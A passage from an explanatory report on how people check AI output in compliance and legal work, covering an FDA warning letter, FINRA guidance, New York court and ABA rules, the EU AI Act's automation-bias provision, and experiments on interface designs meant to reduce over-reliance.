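If that is accurate, it is an unusually pure error of omission, and nobody at the company knew enough to notice the gap.

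The explanation calls for caution because it was convenient for the company, and the FDA does not describe what the company asked the AI or what the AI answered. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the facility, and untested ingredients. A business with those problems might well have skipped process validation even if it had not used AI. The case is good evidence that "the AI didn't tell us" is no defence, but weaker evidence that AI caused the violation.

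The FDA wrote that if the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for this work. That would help with wrong statements, but it could miss omissions. Someone who has never heard of process validation could read every page of the AI's procedures and approve them. A better check would be to list everything the regulations require and then look for each item in the documents. The reviewer would then not need to know in advance what was missing.

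DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) says the letter is the first in which the FDA has cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI in its manufacturing duties. A compliance consultant quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) said that three earlier letters had mentioned AI, but this was the first to go into detail.

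### What professionals say about checking

Some professionals say they trust nothing an AI tool produces. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 experienced people in law, health care, finance and other fields. They recruited participants by word of mouth between July and September 2024, concentrating on fields with heavy compliance pressure. The interviews were in Chinese and lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

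Participants described a "zero-trust" approach, in which they treated every AI output as an unverified draft and checked it in full. An analyst complained that this saved no time and only added to the "auditing" workload. A corporate lawyer said the company had no formal AI policy, so staff worked in a "gray area".

These accounts are self-reported. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given answers that made them look good, and they suggest comparing such accounts with computer logs. This caution is justified because Deloitte's consultants, who had been taught to compare every output with its source, might have described the same zero-trust approach if a researcher had interviewed them in June 2025.

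Interview participants worried a great deal about leaking confidential information, so they removed or deliberately changed details in their questions. This protects clients but could cause errors, because whether a rule applies often depends on the details. If the officer at the payments company hides that customers can hold money overnight, the AI may give an answer that is right only for a product without that feature. The reviewer would not find the error by reading the cited section. They would have to compare the officer's question with the real facts, so the company would need to keep the question as well as the answer.

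The interviews can't show how common any of this is among compliance staff, because the sample was small and the participants came from many fields.

#### A vendor's test of 120 compliance tasks

EQS Group, which sells compliance software, tested six AI models on 120 tasks such as classifying policies, ranking risks and reviewing conflicts of interest. Holmes (2025), one of the company's directors, reported the results in a *Where in the Loop* article. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored above 85% overall. On clear, rule-based tasks, models routinely scored above 90%. Scores varied much more on data analysis, from 28% to 88%. Newer models have since replaced all six.

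EQS counted only three clear hallucinations, a rate of 0.71%. Three is 0.71% of about 420, so the rate seems to cover roughly 70 of the 120 tasks for each model. It probably excludes tasks where the model had little room to invent anything.

Even the best models fell short on perhaps one task in seven, but hallucinations, as EQS defines them, were very rare. Nearly all the errors must have been of other kinds, such as wrong classifications or poor judgments about risk. A reviewer who checks AI output by looking for invented facts would miss most of them.

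Models also performed worse when a task required them to work out what further information they needed. Reviewers have trouble noticing missing information too, so they may overlook the same gap as the model.

Holmes concludes that people should concentrate on checking decisions where an error would do the most legal or ethical damage, such as closing a case or approving an exception to a sanctions check, rather than check every output. This is sensible in principle, because a department that tries to check everything will probably do it badly.

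Checking just the important decisions works only if staff can recognise them in advance. The overnight card looked routine because the AI's answer was that no notice was necessary. A department can partly avoid this problem by choosing what to check based on the question rather than the answer. For example, it could fully research every question about a new product that holds customer money, regardless of the AI's answer, and a random sample of the rest.

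Holmes, whose employer sells compliance software, also recommends specialised compliance AI over general-purpose chatbots. These results do not support that advice, because the two best performers she names are general-purpose models.

None of this evidence shows how often compliance officers, anti-money-laundering analysts or tax advisers detect a wrong AI answer about a rule. EQS tested only the models, and Hu and colleagues recorded what people said without observing what they did. The experiments with auditors described earlier used sound advice, so they could not show whether auditors catch bad advice.

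### What financial regulators say

American securities regulators apply their existing rules to AI. A new section on generative AI in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when a firm uses the technology. One rule requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business, so a firm that relies on AI for part of that supervision may need to consider how accurate the model is. Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui (2026), in *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street*, report that federal securities regulators have stepped up enforcement as firms adopt AI.

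FINRA lists the error that matters most here, "incorrect interpretation of rules, regulations or policies", among the risks to accuracy. It also reports that its members use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them. A summary of a long rule can easily omit an exception, and people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the rule itself.

FINRA's suggested precautions include testing a tool before using it, having people review its output, and regularly checking for errors. FINRA also warns that general-purpose AI agents, which can act without step-by-step instructions, may lack the knowledge needed for complex work in the industry. It describes all of these points as things firms "may want to consider", so they are not new obligations. FINRA does not say what share of errors a reviewer should catch or ask firms to measure it, so a firm could follow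 every suggestion even if its reviewer approves nearly everything.

The most useful suggestion may be to store prompts and outputs and record which version of a model produced them. Suppose an inspector discovers in 2029 that the payments company should have given notice of its overnight card. Instead of reopening every launch file, the company could search its records for everyone who had asked about the same rule, find the other products launched on the basis of the same wrong answer, and correct them before the inspector finds them.

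## Court, professional and EU rules that depend on human review

FINRA leaves brokerage firms to decide how much human review is enough. New York's courts, the American Bar Association and the EU also rely on people to catch AI errors, and none of them specifies what share of errors a reviewer should catch.

### Filing AI-assisted papers in New York

New York's court system adopted a policy on AI in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June as part of the system's rules (22 NYCRR Part 161). It covers briefs, affidavits and other papers that lawyers and parties prepare for the state's courts, but not evidence. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), people may use AI to prepare these papers and should not have to tell the court about it, because anyone who files a paper already has duties that apply with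 or without AI.

The stricter wording is in a model rule at the end of the order, which individual courts can choose to adopt. Under this rule, anyone who uses an AI tool is expected to understand its "capabilities and limitations". The user must also "carefully review the paper" and make sure, without relying on the tool, that the paper contains no invented cases, statutes or other made-up content. Signing the paper certifies that this review took place, and the court can impose sanctions if it didn't.

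The model rule is not a statewide requirement, although the court system's own notice, *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents its wording as part of what Part 161 requires of every lawyer. The difference is modest in practice because, under an older rule, signing any court paper already counts as a promise that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* quotes the committee behind the proposal, which considered that the older rule already effectively requires people to review what they file. A New York judge writes in *AI and the Courts*, an article for the state bar association (NYSBA), that questions remain about how courts will enforce such duties.

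The model rule's certificate covers the errors that are easiest to find. Suppose a lawyer put the AI's answer about the overnight card into a brief. The answer cites a real provision, section 14, and omits the customer-money regulation rather than inventing a rule, so she could probably sign the certificate in good faith even though the conclusion was wrong. Her general duty of competence would still apply, but the certificate would not assure the judge that the brief was free of either error.

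The courts are stricter with their own staff. Williams reports that an interim policy from 2025 treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing by judges and court employees. Under the policy, approval by the courts' technology division means only that a product is technologically safe to use and is not an endorsement of it for a task. A compliance department needs to make the same distinction, because its IT staff can confirm that a tool keeps data confidential without knowing whether it answers notification questions correctly.

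### How much checking Opinion 512 asks for

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in 2024 to explain how its model conduct rules apply to generative AI (GAI). According to the passages Williams quotes, the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer can check less if earlier testing of the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and she can draw on others' expertise to understand the tool.

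This is more realistic than demanding the same check for everything. For example, a firm might use AI to sort 500 contracts by governing law, recheck 100 at random and find one mistake. It would then have a reason to check the next batch of similar contracts more lightly, but not to trust the tool on whether a new product needs a licence.

New York's model rule makes no such allowance for a well-tested tool. A lawyer who follows both can look up every citation, which is quick, and vary the slower checks (reading each source closely and searching for missing law) according to the tool and task. It is hard to know how much to vary them.

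### Process in place of evidence

A lawyer deciding how much to check needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to catch them. Williams argues that the rules assume all three are known, but that existing studies measure only the first, and only for particular products at particular times. A state bar committee conceded that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. It also questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security."

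Lacking this evidence, institutions require procedures instead.

| Procedure | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff attended | Whether they now catch more errors |
| Policy or checklist | Staff had instructions to verify | How much checking this tool and task need |
| Signed certificate | Someone took responsibility | Whether the review worked |
| Small pilot | How the tool did on a few documents | How it does on other tasks, or after an update |

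The policy in *Withers*, for example, required verification without specifying how much. Some institutions also tell users to collect their own data. A New York playbook for legal aid groups recommends tracking the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept the first time, but Williams points out that a high share could mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. Large companies don't seem much better at measurement. In a 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders, 83% could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

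The argument applies less to the simplest checks, since a lawyer doesn't need an error rate to look up a citation. Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools. The missing error rates matter most for misread sources and omissions, where the reviewer has to decide when to stop checking.

A certificate also gives one person a reason to do the check and gives the court someone to hold responsible.

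#### Document review, where lawyers do measure reliability

Williams names technology-assisted review as one exception to the shortage of evidence. Lawyers use this software in American litigation, where each side may have to search a huge collection of emails and files for documents relevant to the case. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade because lawyers can measure how well it performs.

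Suppose the software selects 10,000 documents from a collection of 100,000, and lawyers find that 8,000 of them are relevant. Its precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, is 80%. To estimate how many relevant documents it missed, the lawyers read a random 1,000 of the 90,000 it set aside. They find ten relevant ones, which suggests that it missed about 900 in total. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it selected, is therefore about 8,000 out of 8,900, or 90%.

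This works because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so some misses are tolerable. Williams argues that AI-written documents lack all three features. Checking one can take as much work as writing it, every document is unique, and a single invented case in a brief is a failure, however rarely it happens.

The exception supports the broader argument because it shows that courts will accept measured evidence when they can get it. However, it provides little evidence about human review. The lawyers' labels serve as the correct answers, so the method measures the software's mistakes and assumes the lawyers are right. It therefore gives no rate at which people detect errors, even though this is the best-measured task in legal technology.

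Statistical methods can be used to evaluate generated documents, although Williams writes that they do not apply. The Stanford researchers scored unique answers to more than 200 questions and still obtained useful error rates, and Williams himself calls for error rates by task in his research agenda. Many compliance answers would be easier to score than a brief because they are short and the questions have definite answers. Redoing the research for a random sample of them would reveal omissions, much as sampling the documents that the software set aside does.

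The rules also differ in how much error they tolerate. A single missed notice can be a breach, but FINRA requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, which allows for some mistakes. A measured error rate is therefore more useful to a compliance department than to a lawyer certifying one brief.

### The EU rule that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Laux, a researcher at Oxford, and Ruschemeier, a law professor at Hagen, examined the provision in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). To their knowledge, it is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other psychological bias.

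Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provision does not require providers to reduce that tendency by any amount, or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers miss.

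Article 14 requires an actual check only when an organisation wants to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system. At least two competent people must first verify the match separately, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second approval adds little when it relies on the first, as it did at Pinsent Masons.

#### Whether it covers a compliance assistant

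Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the European Commission has estimated at 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. Apart from AI in products covered by EU safety law, these are specified uses within eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
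- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The list does not include answering a company's questions about its own obligations. The closest category is the administration of justice. Recital 61, an explanatory passage reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 61*, describes systems that help to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to concrete facts. The payments company's AI tool does this too, but the recital is about systems meant for judicial authorities, for people acting on their behalf, or for alternative dispute resolution (ways of settling disputes outside court, such as arbitration). The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives software for drafting court decisions as an example.

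An ordinary compliance assistant therefore almost certainly falls outside Article 14, though this is an inference from the list, because the Act doesn't mention compliance assistants by name. The result could change if a company used the tool for another purpose, such as assessing job applicants, which might bring it under the employment category. The guidelines that the Commission put out for consultation in 2026 (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*) may also affect borderline cases.

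Even providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law moved the start date for the uses listed in the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow.

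A different article does apply to a company that uses a compliance assistant. Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It covers providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems), whether or not the system is high-risk. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but since the amendment they only have to take measures to support its development. Lewis Silkin advises that in practice this means documenting training and awareness programmes, but not certifying each person's competence. The EU had good reason to spare small companies a vague obligation, but the article now requires an activity instead of a result, the same substitution that Williams found in New York.

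#### Who is responsible for awareness, and who could prove it

Article 14 gives the duty to the provider, who can design the screen and write the warnings. But the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias, such as an officer's workload and how much time she has before a launch. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article could plausibly be read to include a duty to raise awareness of the causes a deployer controls.

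They also warn that providers may treat Article 14 as a requirement to display a notice. They reject that reading because, under the same article, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". The exchange at Pinsent Masons supports their view, since Lawyer A received several specific warnings about the invented rule and still sent it to the court.

Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single accepted error does not reveal its cause. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-running the work as an experiment after an error would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could study the working conditions and check the logs for suspiciously quick approvals. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise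 calls it a challenge to define when overseers recognise automation bias. Time stamps would show that someone approved a long answer in four seconds, but not that they had misread a source they opened.

It may also be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose a provider of hiring software defines a result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75% and the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's threshold, so neither accepting nor rejecting the result is clearly a mistake.

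This objection is weaker for compliance questions with a definite answer, such as how many days' notice a firm must give. An employer that planted errors in ordinary work would have a series of decisions to examine instead of a single incident, and wouldn't have to wait for something to go wrong. This would measure detection of errors rather than awareness, but detection is the better thing to measure because in Skitka's flight simulator, people who had learned about both types of error beforehand missed as many events as those who hadn't.

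Laux and Ruschemeier think that because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, it may encourage providers to design systems that make people overrule AI too often, and that the deployer would then bear much of the burden.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Rules that make people responsible for every AI error may remove the reason for using AI. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that efficiency gains from AI create a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he presents the paradox as a hypothesis and reasons that mistakes harm clients more as people trust AI more.

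The overnight card shows how this could happen. The times below are invented, in minutes.

| Task | Without AI | AI, fully checked | AI, no search for missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI and read its answer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Search for relevant rules | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Read the rules and confirm they are in force | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apply them to the product | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Write or edit the note | 20 | 5 | 5 |
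| Total | 100 | 90 | 40 |

With a full check, AI saves ten minutes out of 100. Nearly all of the larger saving in the last column comes from skipping the search that would have found the customer-money regulation.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal site, replies that lawyers already check everything, including memos from juniors, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no studies of how long each task takes lawyers. That objection is fair, but the critique offers little timing data of its own. The trials with law students found large productivity gains from AI, but they did not require the kind of full check shown in the table.

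The comparison with a junior's memo is only partly convincing, because a supervisor often knows how reliable a particular junior is and can ask where she searched. A reader commenting on the critique adds that a lawyer using AI can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, a task that ordinary research didn't create.

Still, checking an answer can take much less time than producing it when the AI finds a requirement. If it answers that a section requires thirty days' notice, the officer can confirm this by reading the section, even if finding it would have taken her hours. She may still have to look for further duties, but she knows she must give notice. To confirm that no notice is required, she has to search everywhere a requirement might be. The paradox is therefore most serious when the AI's answer is that a business can go ahead.

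A department can also match the check to the risk, as Opinion 512 allows. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Suppose the payments company has 100 questions like the one in the table, fully checks the 20 most serious and skips the search for missing rules on the other 80. It would save 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours), half the time the work would take without AI.

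The 80 skipped searches account for about 67 of those hours. If the AI leaves out a relevant rule in 5% of these answers, the company misses four rules that a search might have found, and saves roughly 17 hours for each one. That is worthwhile if the typical missed rule leads to a corrected form, but not if it leads to an unlicensed product. If the AI leaves out a rule in 20% of the answers, the saving falls to about four hours for each missed rule. The company can't tell which figure is closer until it measures how often its own tool omits a relevant rule.

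## Interface designs tested against over-reliance

If fully checking an AI answer takes nearly as long as doing the research without AI, busy people will skip parts of the check. Designers have tried to make checking quicker or harder to skip. In most of their experiments, members of the public answered general questions, but in two, law students worked with real legal documents.

### Highlighting inside legal complaints

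In early 2022, Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) and answer detailed questions about each. The full complaint stayed on the screen beside the questions. Some students also had a one-sentence AI summary, some had AI highlighting in the text, and others had both or neither. The highlighting showed how much each word had influenced the model when it wrote the summary, with darker blue for more influence.

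Students without AI took 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took just under 16, about 30% less, while the summary alone saved no measurable time. Students with both seemed slower than those with only highlighting, though the evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy barely varied, from 85.4% in the group with both to 87.7% in the group with only the summary.

Highlighting is appealing as a safeguard because readers must still read the source passages to use it, whereas they can adopt a summary's conclusion without doing so. The experiment doesn't show that this prevents errors, however, because students given a summary without highlighting were just as accurate. The questions mostly asked for details that a one-sentence summary could not contain, so everyone had to read the complaint.

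Nielsen and colleagues could not fully explain the time saving either. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted. A companion analysis found that they also spent the same share of their time on each part of the document as students without it. This finding is mildly reassuring, because the main danger of highlighting is that readers will jump between marked passages and miss an unmarked exception.

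The researchers chose complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated fit to publish (58 out of 100), so the experiment did not test what happens when the AI is wrong. Two of the four researchers also worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although a contract guaranteed their academic freedom.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test of the same tool that was closer to checking work. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for errors, and one kind of highlighting cut their average time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. Another kind, which marked words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary, saved no time. A test with two people is too small to be conclusive, but it seems a firm should test the specific highlighting it plans to buy.

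### The Los Angeles default-judgment assistant

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County handle as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases and spend about four minutes on each. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so, as in compliance work, there is rarely an opponent to find the errors.

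In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrected paperwork before judgment. They then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant for the people who review requests for default judgment.

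The assistant works through seven legal requirements, such as whether the plaintiff sued within the time limit, and splits most of them into smaller questions. For each question, the reviewer sees a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation and the quotations it relies on. A link opens the original page with the quoted passage highlighted. The reviewer then chooses one of the two options. The court's attorneys and judges still make the final decision on the case.

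The assistant cannot show an invented quotation, because ordinary software searches the case file for each passage the language model picks out and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation from the passages that remain. It can still misread a passage or choose the wrong one.

The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and spent 26% less time on it. The table gives accuracy on the five requirements where unaided students made the most errors.

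| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the AI's accuracy. On the first four requirements, students with the assistant did only one to three points better than the AI alone, and on the last they did slightly worse. They caught most of the AI's errors, but unaided students answered slightly more of those items correctly. The assistant therefore caused some over-reliance, although its correct recommendations more than made up for it.

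Six of the reviews involved a faulty chain of ownership, and students missed half of these with or without AI. With the assistant, they caught 17 of 18 requests that went beyond the complaint, compared with 11 without it, but they also wrongly rejected slightly more of the valid requests (9%, up from 7%).

The list of requirements may be the most useful part of this design for a compliance department. Lawyers wrote it before the AI processed any case, so the AI had to look for evidence on every item and mark the item "Not Satisfied" if it found none. This makes a possible error of omission visible. A payments company could write a similar list for product launches, including an item on whether customers can hold money overnight. The list would still miss any rule that the people writing it forgot.

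A list might help even without AI. Students working without AI also had the list, and they rejected 8 of the 11 requests with the most serious defects. The court itself had rejected none of the 92 requests in the researchers' sample, although six had defects of this kind. The students had more time than court staff, so the list can't explain the whole difference, but Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that it may have raised accuracy. They plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether experienced staff who have handled hundreds of cases use the assistant as carefully as the students did in a single session.

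### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt quick judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the standard experiment on AI advice, which analysed data from 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

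The researchers tried three forcing steps. Some people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a simple delay.

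Across all the meals, though, forcing made almost no difference, with people finding the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any tool that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on rounded averages, but it is a reason not to add such steps to an accurate tool for low-stakes questions.

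Forcing steps also reduce users' goodwill. People found the designs that included them more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A firm that picks its legal AI tool by staff preference could therefore end up with the one that misleads staff most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, adds that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

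For the overnight card, a forcing step could hide the AI's answer until the officer names the rules she thinks apply. A specialist would probably name the customer-money regulation and then notice that it is missing from the answer. A new hire might write nothing useful, so this step helps least when the user doesn't know the rules well.

### Source links and explanations

AI tools usually support an answer with an explanation, source links or both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI answered each question and was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to real web pages, both or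 neither.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires. But adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers almost back to where it started. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

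The best design depends on how accurate the tool is. When Theta was right half the time, people given only sources were the most accurate, at about 53%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right nine times out of ten, those given only sources would reach 69%, compared with 74% for those given both sources and explanations. A firm with a good tool could therefore lose accuracy overall by removing the explanations, even though its staff would catch more errors.

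Sources helped, although participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still got the answer right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. In an earlier part of the study, researchers watched 16 people work through questions, and the click rate was 64%. People evidently check more when observed, so a supervised pilot of a legal AI tool is likely to make the tool look better than it would in ordinary use.

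The result only partly applies to legal answers. The web pages in the experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, so a careful reader could find the right answer in them. In a legal answer, the linked provision may be out of date or have an exception elsewhere. The dermatologists in the earlier experiment usually gave up a correct diagnosis when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Quoting the key passage saves the reader a click, but the quotation may omit text that changes the answer. If the AI quoted only the part of section 14 about new licensed activities and left out the part about material changes, the officer would see accurate text that supported the wrong answer. Showing the whole section with the quoted words marked, much as the Los Angeles assistant opens the full page, is probably safer, though neither study compared a short quotation with a full page.

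### Warnings, uncertainty and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three other designs on 400 online participants. Everyone first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. A second saw red shading on words the model had assigned a low probability. A third got hints that implied an answer without stating it.

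Two of the questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They tested logical reasoning and required no legal knowledge. The table covers only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. The last column applies the measured rates to 100 hypothetical disagreements of this kind, assuming the AI is right in 80 of them, and shows how many times people would correctly follow or reject its advice.

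| Design | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 62 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 68 |
| Uncertain words in red | 52% | 62% | 54 |
| Hints only | 58% | 63% | 59 |

Red shading and hints made people reject more wrong advice, but apparently by making them warier of all advice. On these questions, people also followed correct advice less often with either design, though the drop was not statistically significant. The drop was clearer on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, where the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67% with hints. The hints left people to finish the calculation themselves, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

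Red shading also suits legal answers badly because it marks words to which the model gave a low probability, whether or not the statement is false. A model that has misread section 14 may give a high probability to every word of "no notice is required". A stated confidence level can also be high when the answer is wrong. In the survey of tools for Indian contract law, Meta AI gave near-maximum confidence to all its wrong verdicts. In the experiment with meals, people who saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw only explanations.

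The simple reminder was the only design to improve the balance between following good advice and following bad advice on the LSAT questions. However, each participant answered only two of these questions, and the reminder had no such clear effect on the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people learn to ignore a message they see every time, and much more specific warnings failed at Pinsent Masons.

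People's own confidence could not serve as a safeguard either. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after people made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after they made the right one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, highlights this result alongside the main finding that none of the three designs reliably improved appropriate reliance.

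### Visible contradictions

Some AI answers contradict themselves. When Theta wrongly claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, its explanation gave the figures as 213 million people out of 430 million, about half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions like this in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. People agreed with those three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

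This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers did not create the contradictions or assign them at random, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, people accepted these answers about seven times in ten although the explanations contradicted them, so showing a contradiction on the screen does not reliably stop people from accepting the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but this is still a proposal.

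A compliance tool could look for contradictions by asking one model whether the card needs notice and asking a second to find every rule that could require it. The officer knows where to look if the answers conflict, but she learns little if they agree, since both models may have missed the same regulation.

### When an explanation helps

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance. Summarizing earlier research, Liu and Gao (2026) write in *Trusting the Tool* that this happens only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A maze's solution, for example, could be explained with a line from the entrance to the exit, which is easy to follow. But if following the explanation takes as much effort as solving the maze, people will either ignore it or take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

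The Los Angeles results fit this condition fairly well. The assistant cut the time needed by about 30% on requirements where students would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact, such as a date or a balance. The reduction was smaller and not statistically significant on the chain of ownership, which takes reasoning as well as searching.

An answer about a rule needs several different checks, and the condition holds for only some of them. The suggestions in the last column are inferences from the experiments above, because nobody has tested them on regulatory answers.

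| Check | Easier than working alone? | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes, by a wide margin | A link to the official text |
| The source supports the claim | Usually, if the provision is short | The whole provision and its definitions, with the relevant words marked |
| The source is in force | Yes, if the database records changes | The version date and any later amendments |
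| It covers this jurisdiction and these facts | Yes for the jurisdiction, only partly for the facts | The facts that the answer assumes |
| Nothing is missing | No | A list of required topics, or nothing until the officer has searched |

A very short explanation could help with the fourth check. If the AI's answer about the card began with "This assumes that the product does not change an existing activity", the officer could see at once that the assumption was doubtful. She knows the product better than the AI does, so she can check the assumption faster than she could find the rule.

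For the last check, looking for omissions, a better explanation may do harm. As Williams argues, finding an omission means redoing the work, so a clearer layout can't make it easier. A well-organised account of section 14 would only make the answer look more complete. People were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when Theta gave them an explanation or sources. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask one about 65% of the time if they had neither, and 26% if they had both. In the card example, a follow-up question about other rules might have revealed the customer-money regulation.

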